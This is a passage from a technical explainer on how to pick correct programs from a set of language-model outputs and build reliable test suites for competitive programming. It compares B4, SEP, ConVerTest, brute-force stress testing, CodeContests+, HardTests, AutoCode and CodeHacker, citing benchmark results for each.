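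Chen and colleagues propose a different rule, B4, which supposes in turn that each group is the correct one. The tests that the group passes are then right, and all other tests and programs are wrong. B4 scores how well this fits the full table of passes and failures:

$$B(n_1+1,\;e_1-n_1+1)\cdot B(n_0+1,\;e_0-n_0+\beta)\cdot B(n_x+\alpha,\;N-n_x+1)\cdot B(n_y+\alpha,\;M-n_y+1)$$

Here $B$ is the beta function. The group contains $n_x$ of the $N$ programs and passes $n_y$ of the $M$ tests. Programs outside the group pass $n_1$ of their $e_1$ runs on tests that the group passes, and $n_0$ of their $e_0$ runs on tests that the group fails. A large $\alpha$ favours large groups, and a large $\beta$ penalises a group if other programs often pass the tests that it fails. Chen and colleagues chose this penalty because wrong programs rarely passed wrong tests on HumanEval.

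In the running example, one empty-block program passes two tests that the correct programs fail. The linear and quadratic programs each pass one test that the empty-block program fails. That makes two passes on each side, so the penalties are equal. The rest of the formula favours the correct group by a factor of about 52 with $\alpha$ = 1,000 and $\beta$ = 10,000, one of the settings from the experiments. A second empty-block program doubles the passes that count against the correct group from two to four, and B4 then favours the wrong group by a factor of about 700 million. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that if a model misreads a problem, its wrong tests may exactly match what its wrong programs do.

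B4 still did better than the other rules on the competition-level problems in APPS. Code-davinci-002 wrote 50 programs per problem, and the comparison included only problems with both correct and incorrect programs.

| Rule | Chosen programs that were correct |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 7.9% |
| Largest group | 3.1% |
| Most tests passed | 16.8% |
| CodeT | 17.3% |
| B4, three settings | 23.1–25.2% |

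Choosing from the largest group was worse than choosing at random, so on these problems the wrong programs agreed with each other more than the correct ones did. One possible reason is that Codex often produced trivial programs for hard problems. The CodeT researchers found that about 9% of its programs for both APPS and CodeContests returned a constant or repeated the input. The comparison didn't use example tests, which would have removed many of these programs.

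B4's advantage may not hold for newer models. Menet and colleagues found that with the large Qwen3 model, B4 solved 33.2% of BigCodeBench-Hard, while choosing the program that passed the largest share of tests solved 35.4%. On LeetCode, both rules solved about 25%.

More exact calculation doesn't seem to help either. As a shortcut, B4 treats the programs in a group as all correct or all wrong. Cai (2026), in *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection*, instead calculated each program's exact probability of being correct under the same assumptions. Cai used 1,345 saved sets of 16 programs with their tests, mostly for contest problems. At B4's three standard settings, the exact calculation never changed the choice.

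In 774 of the 1,345 sets, no program passed the available hidden tests, so no selection rule could have found one that did. In another 156 sets, at least two programs passed the hidden tests but differed in which model-written tests they passed. B4 assumes that all correct programs pass the same tests, so either that assumption was false for these sets or some of the programs were wrong and the hidden tests, at most eight per problem, missed the error.

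### Comparing programs without tests

One way to avoid wrong answers is to group programs by behaviour, as AlphaCode did, but to search for inputs that make them behave differently. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with symbolic execution. A tool treats the input as an unknown and records the conditions under which a program takes each path through its code. A solver then looks for an input that meets those conditions and makes two programs give different results.

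The method, SEP, first drops programs that fail the example tests. It then compares each remaining program with one representative of each existing group. If the solver finds an input for which their outputs differ, the program doesn't join that group. If it finds none within the time limit of 15 seconds per condition, SEP treats the two programs as equivalent. Where the problem statement lists limits on the input, SEP passes them to the solver so that it doesn't search forbidden inputs. Finally, SEP picks a program from the largest group.

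In the running example, a solver could use the list [-1], which random testing would rarely produce, to separate the linear program from the empty-block program. The solver would still group the linear and quadratic programs together, because their outputs are always equal.

Cho and colleagues tested seven models with 4 to 20 billion parameters on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more hidden tests, and on 438 problems from LiveCodeBench. Each model wrote ten programs per problem. The averages over the seven models were as follows.

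| Method | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One program at random | 75.4% | 56.5% |
| CodeT | 79.3% | 61.1% |
| SEP | 82.6% | 64.7% |
| Perfect choice among ten | 87.3% | 70.4% |

Much of SEP's lead over CodeT may come from filtering with the example tests. Without this filter, SEP's average fell by 4.4 percentage points on HumanEval+ and 4.0 on LiveCodeBench, slightly more than its lead on each. The number of LiveCodeBench cases in which the largest group was mostly wrong also rose from 78 to 151. Cho and colleagues describe their version of CodeT as using only model-written tests, so giving it the same filter might close the gap.

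SEP takes less computation than CodeT because it needs no further output from the model. For all of LiveCodeBench, SEP's comparisons took about 43 minutes on an ordinary desktop processor, while writing tests for CodeT took more than 11 hours on an H100, a chip designed for AI. But SEP's time-limited search can miss differences between programs, especially those with complicated loops. On LiveCodeBench, Cho and colleagues found that SEP's decisions were right 87% of the time for pairs that included at least one correct program.

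### Removing the wrong tests

Another approach is to use the model's answers but discard those that look wrong. *Consistency Meets Verification* (Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called ConVerTest. The model first writes a set of test inputs without expected outputs. It then completes each test several times, and ConVerTest keeps the most common version. Separately, the model writes several programs, asking itself questions about each draft and revising it if the answers reveal a fault. ConVerTest selects one of these programs with CodeT's square-root score and discards every test that program fails.

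Taherkhani and colleagues tried this on BigCodeBench-Hard and on LBPP, a set of 161 Python problems written to be harder than HumanEval. They counted a test as valid if the reference solution passed it.

| Model and benchmark | Whole test in one step | After the vote on answers | After discarding tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, BigCodeBench-Hard | 62% | 76% | 91% |
| Qwen3-Coder, LBPP | 54% | 73% | 88% |
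| GPT-5 mini, BigCodeBench-Hard | 61% | 72% | 86% |
| GPT-5 mini, LBPP | 70% | 77% | 84% |

The last step kept 91–96% of the valid tests in these four cases. The researchers also made small changes to the reference solutions to introduce errors, and the share of these errors that the remaining tests caught was at most two percentage points lower than before the step.

The method may make the tests worse on some problems, which these averages would not show. Taherkhani and colleagues examined 100 invalid tests and found that 28 expected behaviour that the task did not specify. Another 15 were based on a misunderstanding of the task, and 12 on a misreading of an edge case. A model can easily make the same mistakes in its programs, and a vote among its own answers will not remove an error that most of them share.

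In the running example, the last step can make the set of five tests better or worse. With one empty-block program in the pool, the square-root score selects a correct program. ConVerTest would then discard the tests for [-1] and [-3, -3], leaving three tests that are all correct. With two empty-block programs, the score would select one of them, and ConVerTest would discard the test for [-5, -2], the only correct test that exposes the error. The share of correct tests would fall from three in five to two in four, and the wrong program would pass every remaining test.

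## Can a slow, simple program supply the correct answers?

A model can write a brute-force solution and run it to get the expected outputs, instead of writing each output itself. Contestants check their own programs this way and call it stress testing. The method relies on slow programs being easier to get right than fast ones. Their algorithms often are, but a model that misreads the problem is likely to get both programs wrong.

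### Stress testing

A contestant who doubts a fast program writes a second, simpler one and runs both on small random inputs until they disagree.

```
repeat many times:
    a = random list of 1 to 3 integers from -5 to 5
    if fast(a) != brute(a):
        print a, fast(a), brute(a)
        stop
```

In the running example, suppose the fast program is the empty-block program and the brute-force solution is the quadratic program. A run might go like this:

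| Random list | Empty-block | Quadratic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| [4, -1] | 4 | 4 | continue |
| [0, -3, 2] | 2 | 2 | continue |
| [-5, -2] | 0 | -2 | stop |

Short lists expose this error more often than long ones. About a quarter of this loop's lists contain only negative numbers, compared with one in a thousand random lists of ten numbers. The loop therefore has about a 94% chance of finding the error within ten tries. Gonzalez Rosales notes in a freeCodeCamp tutorial that a computer can run thousands of such cases in seconds. Problem-setters use the method too, and *AutoCode* (2025) applies it to new problems that a model has written.

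A mismatch shows that one of the programs is wrong, but not which one. A guide for contestants, *stress testing workflow*, advises stopping "only after the first mismatch is explained". For [-5, -2], a contestant can check the answer by adding up the three blocks by hand, but an automated system usually has to assume that the brute-force solution is right.

### How ALGO automated it

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ALGO*, had a language model write both the brute-force solution and the test generator. They used ChatGPT Code Interpreter, a version of GPT-3.5 that could run Python:

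1. The model writes a program that searches exhaustively through all combinations of the relevant variables. If the program fails an example test, the model writes another.
2. The model writes a test generator and a validator. ALGO limits each input variable to a length of 10 and skips inputs on which the brute-force program runs out of time.
3. ALGO runs each candidate program on these inputs and compares its outputs with those of the brute-force program.
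4. ALGO uses the results to rank the candidates, or returns the failed tests to the model that is writing them.

In one LeetCode problem, a group of mechanics must repair some cars as quickly as possible. A mechanic of rank $r$ needs $rn^2$ minutes to repair $n$ cars, and all the mechanics work at the same time. For ten cars and mechanics of ranks 1, 2, 3 and 4, there are 286 ways to divide the cars, and the best takes 16 minutes. ALGO's brute-force program tried every division. A candidate that assigned cars greedily, one mechanic after another, gave a different answer, so ALGO rejected it. Another candidate used binary search. It picked a time, counted the cars that the mechanics could finish, and raised or lowered the time accordingly. Its answer matched the brute-force program's, and the official judge accepted it. The brute-force program would be far too slow to submit, since there are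 more than four trillion ways to divide 100 cars among ten mechanics.

The comparison can also guide the search for a fast program. In one version, ALGO prompted the model to try a different type of algorithm each time, such as sorting or binary search, and used the brute-force program to identify which attempt worked. In another, a smaller model wrote programs one token at a time, and ALGO used its tests to help choose which partial programs to continue.

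Zhang and colleagues also compared how often ChatGPT wrote a correct program when asked for brute force and when asked for an efficient solution.

| Problems | Brute force | Efficient solution |
|---|---|---|
| 35 recent LeetCode problems | 88.5% | 41.2% |
| CodeContests | 72.0% | 7.9% |
| HumanEval | 70.1% | 72.5% |

The researchers ignored time limits for both kinds of program, so the efficient solutions that failed were wrong, not just slow. Asking for brute force made little difference on HumanEval, where the tasks mostly describe what the code should do and leave no algorithm to find. This fits the idea that brute force helps by removing the need for a clever algorithm. But the brute-force programs also had to pass the example tests before the researchers scored them, which may account for some of the gap on the other two sets.

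### What ALGO gained

The most direct comparison used 20 ChatGPT programs per problem and changed only the tests used to choose among them. With one submission per problem, the programs chosen using only the example tests solved 4.4% of CodeContests problems. The figure was 6.8% with tests whose answers ChatGPT wrote directly, and 12.0% with ALGO's tests. Today's models solve far more of these problems, but the comparison still suggests that computing test answers by brute force is better than having a model write them.

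The advantage shrank with more submissions. With seven per problem, the three kinds of tests solved 12.2%, 11.7% and 14.0%.

Zhang and colleagues also applied ALGO to 1,000 Codex programs per problem. With one submission, ALGO solved 5.6% of the problems and CodeT solved 2.1%. The comparison did not include selection with the example tests alone, so it doesn't show how much the brute-force answers added.

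ALGO's verdicts agreed with the official judge's 95% of the time on CodeContests, but this is weak evidence that its tests are good. Only 4.4% of ChatGPT's programs for these problems were correct, so tests that rejected every program would have agreed with the judge about as often. On the 35 LeetCode problems, where more programs were correct, agreement was 74%, compared with 69% for the example tests, a difference of two programs.

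### Brute-force checks that o3 learned to write

In ALGO, researchers decided that the model should write a brute-force program. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that OpenAI's o3 learned to do this through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. When an answer was hard to check, o3 often wrote a simple brute-force solution and compared its outputs with those of its faster program.

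The published example is a short Python test for a string problem. It generates one random string of the letters "a" and "b" for each length $n$ from 1 to 4 and each value of a second parameter, $m$, from 1 to $n$, which gives ten combinations. The brute-force function returns a list of answers, and the test compares the first, middle and last of them with the fast program's output. The test made at most 30 comparisons, all of which matched, and printed "random small tests passed".

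This is a light test even of small inputs. Only 98 pairs of a string and a value of $m$ are possible at these lengths, so o3 could have checked them all. The test also doesn't show whether the fast program is fast enough, because no string has more than four letters.

The example doesn't show how many problems o3 solved because of such checks. OpenAI credits them with making the clustering and scoring of its earlier IOI system unnecessary, and o3 scored above the gold-medal threshold with 50 submissions per problem. But o3 had also received more training, so its programs were probably better even before the checks. OpenAI still had to choose 50 of 1,024 programs for each problem, and it chose those on which o3 had spent the most computation. Measuring the value of the checks would require comparing the same model with and without them.

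### Which errors does brute force remove?

A brute-force program avoids the errors that come from optimizing for speed. The quadratic program adds up every block, while the linear program depends on a less obvious rule for updating its running sum. A model could get this rule wrong and still write the quadratic program correctly.

However, if the model misinterprets the problem, both programs are likely to be wrong in the same way. For example, if it misses the phrase "one or more numbers", its brute-force program might start with `best = 0` instead of `best = a[0]`, which allows an empty block. This program prints 0 for [-5, -2] instead of -2, so the stress test would reject a correct linear-time program. The test would never reject a linear-time program that also allows an empty block, because its output would match the brute-force program's on every list.

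*MAS-Algorithm* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how common these errors are. It used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to compare failed programs from Qwen models with accepted solutions and classify the errors. The table combines some of the paper's categories and adds a judgement about brute force.

| Error | Share of failures | Would brute force avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Method too slow | 13.4% | Yes |
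| Flaw in a fast method, such as an unjustified greedy step | 9.3% | Usually |
| Wrong abstract problem | 28.5% | Sometimes |
| Statement misread, condition ignored or wrong quantity computed | 16.4% | No |

The largest category is the hardest to judge. One program treated a general network as if it had no loops. A brute-force program might avoid this mistake by following every path, but not if the model wrote it assuming that the problem ruled out loops. The misreadings are easier to judge. One program treated a string of zeros and ones as a binary number when the problem meant a decimal one, and another looked for a palindrome inside a string when the whole string had to be one. A brute-force program that repeated either mistake would give wrong answers even if it tried every possibility.

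Another experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests that understanding the problem matters a great deal. After they had GPT-5.2 rewrite the problem statements more clearly, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 52.1% of the problems, up from 38.9%. Some of this gain may have come from hints about how to solve the problems, because GPT-5.2 used correct solutions to explain ambiguous terms.

Example tests catch some misreadings. *Solvita* (2026), another system for solving contest problems, has the model run its brute-force program on every example test before using it. According to its prompt, a wrong output means the model has misunderstood the problem or the program has a bug. This check doesn't help in the running example, because the program that allows an empty block prints the expected 3 for [1, -2, 3].

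Shared misreadings also change how errors are spread across the tests. A model that writes each answer separately may get [-5, -2] right and [-1] wrong. But a brute-force program that allows an empty block gets every list of negative numbers wrong, so generating more of these lists only adds more wrong answers.

### How often are the programs right?

More recent studies have tested newer models on harder problems. *CP-Agent* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sampled 16 brute-force programs per problem and accepted an answer only if at least nine of them gave it. It used up to 32 inputs for each of 167 problems from LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult contest problems. The table shows, for each model, the share of problems it solved with a single program and the share for which the vote produced at least one test.

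| Model | Solved directly | At least one test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 39.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 26.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Chat | 25.8% | 70.1% |

These models could often write programs that gave the same answers to small cases of problems the models couldn't solve efficiently. But a problem counted even if the programs gave the same answer on only one input, and that answer could be wrong.

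To measure the tests' reliability, the researchers ran them on 117 programs that had already passed the example tests. The tests rejected 40 of the 51 wrong programs, a true negative rate of 78%. They also rejected 19 of the 66 correct programs, so the true positive rate was 71%. Of the programs that passed, 81% were correct, compared with 56% of all 117. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Chat, adding these tests to a version of CP-Agent without its memory of past repairs raised the share of problems solved from 44.3% to 46.1%, or about three more problems.

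Some of the 19 false negatives may have occurred because most of the 16 brute-force programs misread the problem in the same way, which voting can't correct. In others, a correct program may have printed a different acceptable answer.

Another test found far fewer false negatives. In *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write one brute-force program for each of 165 problems from AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. The resulting tests rejected 2.2% of correct programs and accepted 17.7% of wrong ones. An older method, in which Claude wrote the answers directly, rejected 2.6% and accepted 32.5%. The researchers also used harder inputs and added a test for speed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of brute force. The problems may have been easier than CP-Agent's; at least one came from a contest for beginners.

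That problem gives two rows of cards, where each card has either a letter or a wildcard that can stand for any of seven letters, and asks whether rearranging the cards can make the rows match. Claude couldn't solve it directly, but its brute-force program, which tried every replacement for the wildcards, gave correct answers on all the tests. The program is too slow for large inputs, because ten wildcards already allow 282 million combinations and each row can have up to 200,000 cards.

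Xu and colleagues are more pessimistic. They asked five Qwen3 models for brute-force programs and counted a program as successful if the judge either accepted it or stopped it for taking too long. This measure is generous, since a program that ran out of time might have given a wrong answer later. The models still failed on a substantial share of the problems, and Xu and colleagues concluded that brute-force checks were "not yet reliable". They mainly blamed the models' poor understanding of the problems.

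These results don't necessarily contradict ALGO's. ALGO kept generating programs until one passed the example tests, which removes many bad ones, and its problems may have been easier. None of these studies used the strongest models of late 2026, which probably write more reliable brute-force programs. Better models make fewer algorithmic errors and misread fewer problems, but when they do misread one, the two programs can still agree on a wrong answer.

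### What small inputs can't check

Even a correct brute-force program can supply answers only for small inputs, and some errors appear only in large ones. Suppose the numbers in the running example can be as large as a million, and a contestant writes the linear-time program in C++ with 32-bit integers, which hold values up to about 2.1 billion. Ten numbers add up to at most 10 million, so the program passes every short test. A full-size list can add up to 200 billion, which causes an overflow and usually a wrong answer.

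Small inputs also fail to expose slow programs. In the running example, the quadratic program would pass a stress test against any other correct program. To catch slow programs, He and colleagues add one test at the maximum size. It has no expected output, and a program passes if it finishes in time. With a full-size list, this test would reject the quadratic program, but not a fast program that overflowed and printed the wrong sum.

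Some problems have several correct answers, such as those that ask for the position of the best block. Comparing outputs directly can raise a false alarm on these problems, because two correct programs can print different answers. PR_0202, a Codeforces user, recommends using a checker instead. For the best block, the checker could add up the numbers at the printed position and compare the sum with the best sum that the brute-force program found. In the dataset of He and colleagues, 25.4% of the problems needed a special program to compare outputs.

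For some problems, a useful brute-force program may not exist. A puzzle on a large board of fixed size may have no small version to search exhaustively. In interactive problems, the solution exchanges messages with the judge instead of reading all its input at the start, so a test also needs a program that acts as the judge. If the judge program implements the rules incorrectly, a correct solution can fail even though no expected output is wrong.

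## Why is it hard to build a correct test suite?

Contest sites rarely publish all their tests, so researchers who want to check programs themselves have to build their own test suites. For old problems, they can compute the expected outputs by running programs that the official judge has already accepted. Their suites still contain many errors. In the running example, a suite could be wrong in at least five ways.

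| Fault | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid input | An empty list | Correct programs crash and fail |
| Wrong expected output | 0 for [-5, -2] | Correct programs fail, and the empty-block program passes |
| Missing corner case | No list with only negative numbers | The empty-block program passes |
| Inputs too small | No list longer than ten numbers | The quadratic program passes |
| No checker | The task is to print the position of the best block, and the suite accepts only one of two tied positions | Correct programs that print the other position fail |

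Invalid inputs, wrong outputs and missing checkers mainly cause false negatives. Missing corner cases cause false positives, and small inputs cause slow positives.

Adding tests can reduce false positives, but it can also make false negatives more common, because a program has to pass every test. If each test independently had a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting a correct program, a suite of 12 tests would reject that program 11% of the time, and a suite of 200 would reject it 87% of the time.

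### Mutated tests in CodeContests

CodeContests, the dataset behind AlphaCode, started with the tests that Codeforces shows after a contest, but Codeforces cuts off tests longer than about 400 characters. A full-size list in the running example takes about 400,000 characters even if every number has one digit, so the largest tests were missing.

Li and colleagues made more tests by mutating existing inputs. They randomly raised or lowered integers, swapped or changed characters in strings, and flipped bits in binary inputs. They ran 30 correct programs on each new input and kept it only if all 30 gave the same output, which became the expected output. They stopped at 200 new tests per problem or after 10 hours of processor time. For the validation and test problems, they also required at least five tests, with at least two different expected outputs among them, so that a program couldn't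 pass by always printing "YES".

These steps raised the average number of tests per validation problem from about 12 to 204. The hand check of 50 accepted programs described earlier used these improved tests. With the original tests, the same kind of check found far more programs that were wrong or too slow.

| Tests | Accepted programs that were wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 88% |
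| With mutated tests and filtering | 4% | 46% |

The new tests removed most of the wrong programs but not the slow ones. Programs that were correct but too slow made up 26% of the accepted programs before the change and 42% after it. This would be expected from mutation, because changing the numbers in a short list doesn't make it longer. The 4% rate of wrong programs is based on two programs out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%.

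Agreement among 30 correct programs doesn't guarantee that an input is valid. Suppose the input starts with the length of the list, as is common in contests, and a mutation changes the length of [-5, -2] from 2 to 3. Many C++ programs store the list in an array that initially contains zeros. With no third number to read, they would leave a 0 in its place and print 0 as the largest sum. If all 30 programs worked this way, the test would enter the suite with 0 as its expected output. A correct Python program that ignored the stated length would print -2 and fail, and the empty-block program would pass.

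Li and colleagues had no checkers for individual problems. They ignored differences in spacing and capitalization, and treated decimal numbers as equal if they differed by less than 0.00001. They assumed that a problem had several right answers if, on any test, correct human programs gave at least five different outputs, or at least two outputs that each came from more than one program. About a quarter of the validation problems met this condition. For these, the expected output was the one that most human programs gave, so a correct program could fail for giving a less common answer. The researchers also tried accepting any output that a correct human program gave. This reduced false negatives but led to many more false positives.

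### Tests that reject correct programs

Li and colleagues checked by hand only programs that the tests had accepted. For CodeContests+, Wang and colleagues also checked whether the tests accepted correct programs. They used 1.72 million human submissions to 10,166 problems, with up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect per problem. On more than 4,000 of these problems, the CodeContests tests rejected at least 90% of the correct programs. The tests also rejected at least 90% of the incorrect ones, so they looked excellent when judged by true negative rate alone.

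Wang and colleagues blamed invalid inputs and missing checkers. They had a model write a validator for each problem and ran these validators on the 1.18 million mutated tests in CodeContests, of which only 67.1% passed. Some of the validators may have been too strict, but Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), who repaired their validators in *CodeHacker*, found a similar figure, judging 71.4% of the CodeContests tests valid on a sample of 2,000 problems.

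These results are consistent with the 4% figure, which is the share of accepted programs that were wrong, whereas the 4,000 problems are ones where the tests rejected correct programs. The hand check was unlikely to find such problems because Li and colleagues drew their 50 from those their model had solved, and a model is unlikely to appear to solve a problem if the tests reject nearly every correct program.

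The two studies also used different parts of the dataset. Li and colleagues checked validation problems, which all came from Codeforces and had passed the filter for weak tests. The validation and test sets together contain only 282 problems, so nearly all of the 10,166 in the later study must have been training problems. Many of those came from older collections, and Li and colleagues did not apply the filter to them.

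Even two figures for false positives may not be comparable. The 4% is the share of accepted programs that are wrong, but many later studies report the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, which *AutoCode* puts at 7.7% for CodeContests. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs for a hard problem and ten are correct. Tests that accept every correct program and 7.7% of the wrong ones would accept ten correct programs and about 76 wrong ones, so 88% of the accepted programs would be wrong. If most of the 1,000 programs were correct, only a small share of the accepted ones would be wrong.

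### Generators, validators and checkers

Wang and colleagues replaced the mutated tests with tests produced by programs that a model wrote. One copy of the model, the generator agent, reads the problem statement, lists the constraints and considers what mistakes contestants might make. It then writes a test generator and about 20 commands for running it with different settings. For a problem about a garden, for example, the settings include the grid size and whether the important squares lie in the corners, in a line or in a block. Running a command again with a new random seed gives another test. Because the generator is a program, it can produce inputs far longer than a model could write directly.

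A second agent writes the validator, which checks every input and reports which constraint an invalid input breaks and where. The generator agent uses these reports to revise its program until all the inputs pass. If the validator rejects any of the example inputs in the problem statement, the second agent revises the validator. Once an input passes, a known correct program produces the expected output.

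A third agent provides the checker. If only one answer is right, it chooses a ready-made checker, such as one that compares whole numbers or allows small differences between decimals. If several answers are right, it writes a new checker. In the garden problem, a contestant has to connect the important squares with concrete while destroying as few flowers as possible, and many layouts can be equally good. The checker adds up the flowers under the contestant's concrete and compares the total with the correct program's total. It also checks that the concrete covers and connects all the important squares.

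The new tests were better even when there were fewer of them. Wang and colleagues counted the problems whose tests had both a high true positive rate and a high true negative rate. With an average of 25 tests per problem, CodeContests+ had over 80% more of these problems than CodeContests, which had about four times as many tests. With 98 tests per problem, it had almost twice as many as CodeContests.

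One of the new tests also exposed an error in a program that had passed all the official tests for a Codeforces problem. The program printed 2 when the answer was 3. Rejecting it is correct, but the rejection would count as a false negative if the suite were compared with the official verdicts.

### Inputs that expose slow programs

A large input doesn't always make an inefficient program run slowly. He et al. give the example of an AtCoder problem about a row of up to 100,000 squares of different heights. The task is to find the most moves a player can make by starting on any square and moving right as long as the next square is no higher. One model wrote a program that counted the moves from every starting square. On a long random row, the player soon meets a higher square, so the program finishes quickly. On a row that goes steadily downhill, the program has to count about five billion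 moves and runs out of time.

To find such cases, He and colleagues had GPT-4o produce four kinds of input for their dataset, HardTests:

- It writes ten short inputs directly, similar to the examples in the problem statement.
- It writes a generator for random inputs across the permitted range, which runs 20 times.
- If a problem has a few types of answer, such as "YES" and "NO", it instead writes a separate generator for each type, because random inputs might nearly always give the same answer.
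- It describes flawed programs that a contestant might write, and then writes generators for inputs that would break them. The downhill row came from one of these.

A model-written validator removes invalid inputs. Up to eight human-written programs then compute the outputs, and the researchers keep a problem only if two of the programs agree on more than 90% of the inputs. The whole process costs about $0.23 per problem.

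He and colleagues compared HardTests with CodeContests and TACO, an earlier dataset whose test inputs came directly from a model. They measured what share of the accepted programs were correct, using programs from three sources.

| Programs written by | TACO | CodeContests | HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.0% | 51.6% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 84.7% | 93.2% |
| Human contestants | 81.5% | 77.9% | 79.1% |

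HardTests also rejected fewer correct programs. Its true positive rate was 92–96%, compared with 86–89% for CodeContests and 75–81% for TACO. But HardTests was no better than TACO at rejecting incorrect programs written by human contestants. He et al. suggest this is because people write fewer slow programs than models do. Among the incorrect programs, 14.9% of those by people and 30.0% of those by models exceeded the time limit.

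Most of the gain for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B came from the generators. With only the short inputs that GPT-4o wrote directly, 42.4% of the accepted programs were correct. Adding the random inputs and those for each type of answer raised this to 64.7%, and adding the inputs aimed at flawed programs raised it to 79.2%. The share of correct programs that passed fell by less than one percentage point.

A test suite needs good checkers as well as good inputs. One AtCoder problem asks for one number divided by another and allows an error of up to 0.001. A correct program that printed ten decimal places passed the official tests and HardTests but failed TACO's tests, which compared its output with the expected text.

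### How do the suites compare?

*AutoCode*, which stress tests new problems, also builds tests for existing ones. It compares several versions of each tool and keeps the best. For the validator, a model first writes 10 valid inputs and 30 that break the rules slightly. It then writes three validators, and AutoCode keeps the one that classifies the most inputs correctly. It chooses a checker in the same way, using 40 sample outputs with known verdicts. The test inputs include exhaustive small cases, large random and extreme cases, and cases designed to make slow programs exceed the time limit.

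AutoCode also handles interactive problems, which need a program that acts as the judge. The model introduces small errors into a correct solution, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". It then writes three judge programs, and AutoCode looks for the one that accepts the original solution and rejects the most altered versions.

AutoCode compared five test suites on the same 7,538 problems, using 13 correct and 13 incorrect human programs for each problem. OpenAI's o3 wrote AutoCode's tests.

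| Suite | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 7.7% | 46.3% |
| CodeContests+ | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| TACO | 11.5% | 26.9% |
| HardTests | 12.1% | 25.8% |
| AutoCode | 3.7% | 14.1% |

All five suites made more errors on correct programs than on wrong ones, which *AutoCode* attributes largely to invalid inputs. The CodeContests tests accepted few wrong programs but rejected nearly half of the correct ones, which fits both earlier findings.

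However, these rates vary greatly between studies. HardTests rejected 25.8% of correct human programs here but only 7.0% in He and colleagues' own comparison. The two studies used different problems and submissions, and may also have used different checkers or time limits. Each suite also did best overall in its own developers' study.

Shi and colleagues provide some evidence about the cause. They removed invalid tests from all the suites before comparing them, and used improved checkers for problems that needed special judging. CodeContests then rejected only 1.0% of correct programs on 1,000 problems that didn't need special judging, but still rejected 15.3% on 1,000 that did. It also accepted 22–24% of wrong programs, far more than the 7.7% in the AutoCode comparison. Part of this difference could be due to removing the invalid tests, because a test that makes every program fail also rejects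 the wrong ones.

Newer models can do much better than the table suggests, at least under some conditions. AutoCode also used GPT-5 to write tests for 720 recent Codeforces problems, including interactive ones. The tests accepted 1.3% of wrong programs and rejected 1.2% of correct ones. They agreed with the judge on 98.7% of programs, but a suite that rejected everything would have agreed on 75%, because all the programs came from language models and only a quarter were correct. On about one problem in seven, the tests disagreed with the judge about at least one of the problem's 33 programs.

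Removing any one of AutoCode's three kinds of test input made little difference in this experiment. For example, without the exhaustive small cases, the tests accepted 1.7% of wrong programs, up from 1.3%. The wording of the prompts mattered more for correct programs. With less refined prompts, the tests rejected 2.9% of them instead of 1.2%.

### Covering many bugs or exposing one

A general test suite needs to catch as many different errors as possible, while a contestant "hacking" a rival on Codeforces tries to break one particular program. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (Yang, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two tasks. Its benchmark, TestCase-Eval, has 500 Codeforces problems from 2024, each with 200 incorrect programs written by people.

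In the first task, a model sees only the problem statement and writes $N$ test inputs. If $F(t_i)$ is the set of wrong programs that input $t_i$ exposes, and $F$ is the set of all wrong programs, the score is the share that at least one input exposes:

$$\frac{|F(t_1) \cup F(t_2) \cup \cdots \cup F(t_N)|}{|F|}.$$

In the second task, the model also sees one of the wrong programs and gets one attempt to write an input that makes it fail. Two experienced contestants did both tasks on 20 of the problems.

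| | One general input | Twenty general inputs | One input for a given program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 56.2% | 97.2% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.8% | 95.7% | 43.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.3% | 80.0% | 36.5% |

Qwen3-32B nearly matched the experts with 20 general inputs. But seeing the wrong program helped the experts a great deal and did not seem to help the models. Both models exposed a smaller share of the wrong programs when they could read the code than when they wrote one general input without it. The task that showed the code used a smaller sample of the wrong programs, which may explain part of the drop. Still, the models seem to have relied on typical corner cases instead of working out where each program would fail.

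One general input can catch so many errors partly because the Codeforces format often puts many separate cases in a single input, as in 439 of the 500 problems. If the running example used this format, one input could include [-1], [-5, -2] and dozens of other short lists.

The models were especially weak at exposing slow programs. Qwen3-32B exposed 52.2% of the programs that gave wrong answers but only 21.2% of those that exceeded the time limit. Yang and colleagues prompted the models to write a small input directly instead of a program to generate one, which contributed to this weakness. They also excluded problems with several right answers, so the benchmark doesn't test whether models can write checkers.

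### Attacking programs that slip through

Shi and colleagues built CodeHacker, an agent with more ways to find a bug. It can run the incorrect program on small inputs to test an idea, and it can use Python to calculate whether a number will overflow or how many steps a program will take. It then writes a generator that can produce a full-size input. A known correct program supplies the expected output.

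CodeHacker also has a method for breaking programs that compare long strings by hashing, which reduces each string to a number. If two different strings produce the same number, the program treats them as equal. With a billion possible numbers, a computer needs to try only tens of thousands of random strings before such a pair becomes likely. About 0.4% of the programs used the kind of hashing that this method targets, and CodeHacker broke all of them.

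The researchers tested the agent, CodeHacker, on wrong programs that CodeContests+ had accepted and the official judge had rejected. These are harder to break than ordinary wrong programs because a good test suite has already missed them. With DeepSeek V3.2 as its language model, CodeHacker broke 64.8% of them, but only 23.8% with the model's reasoning mode turned off. It broke 51.4% with GPT-5 mini and 35.7% with Gemini 3 Flash.

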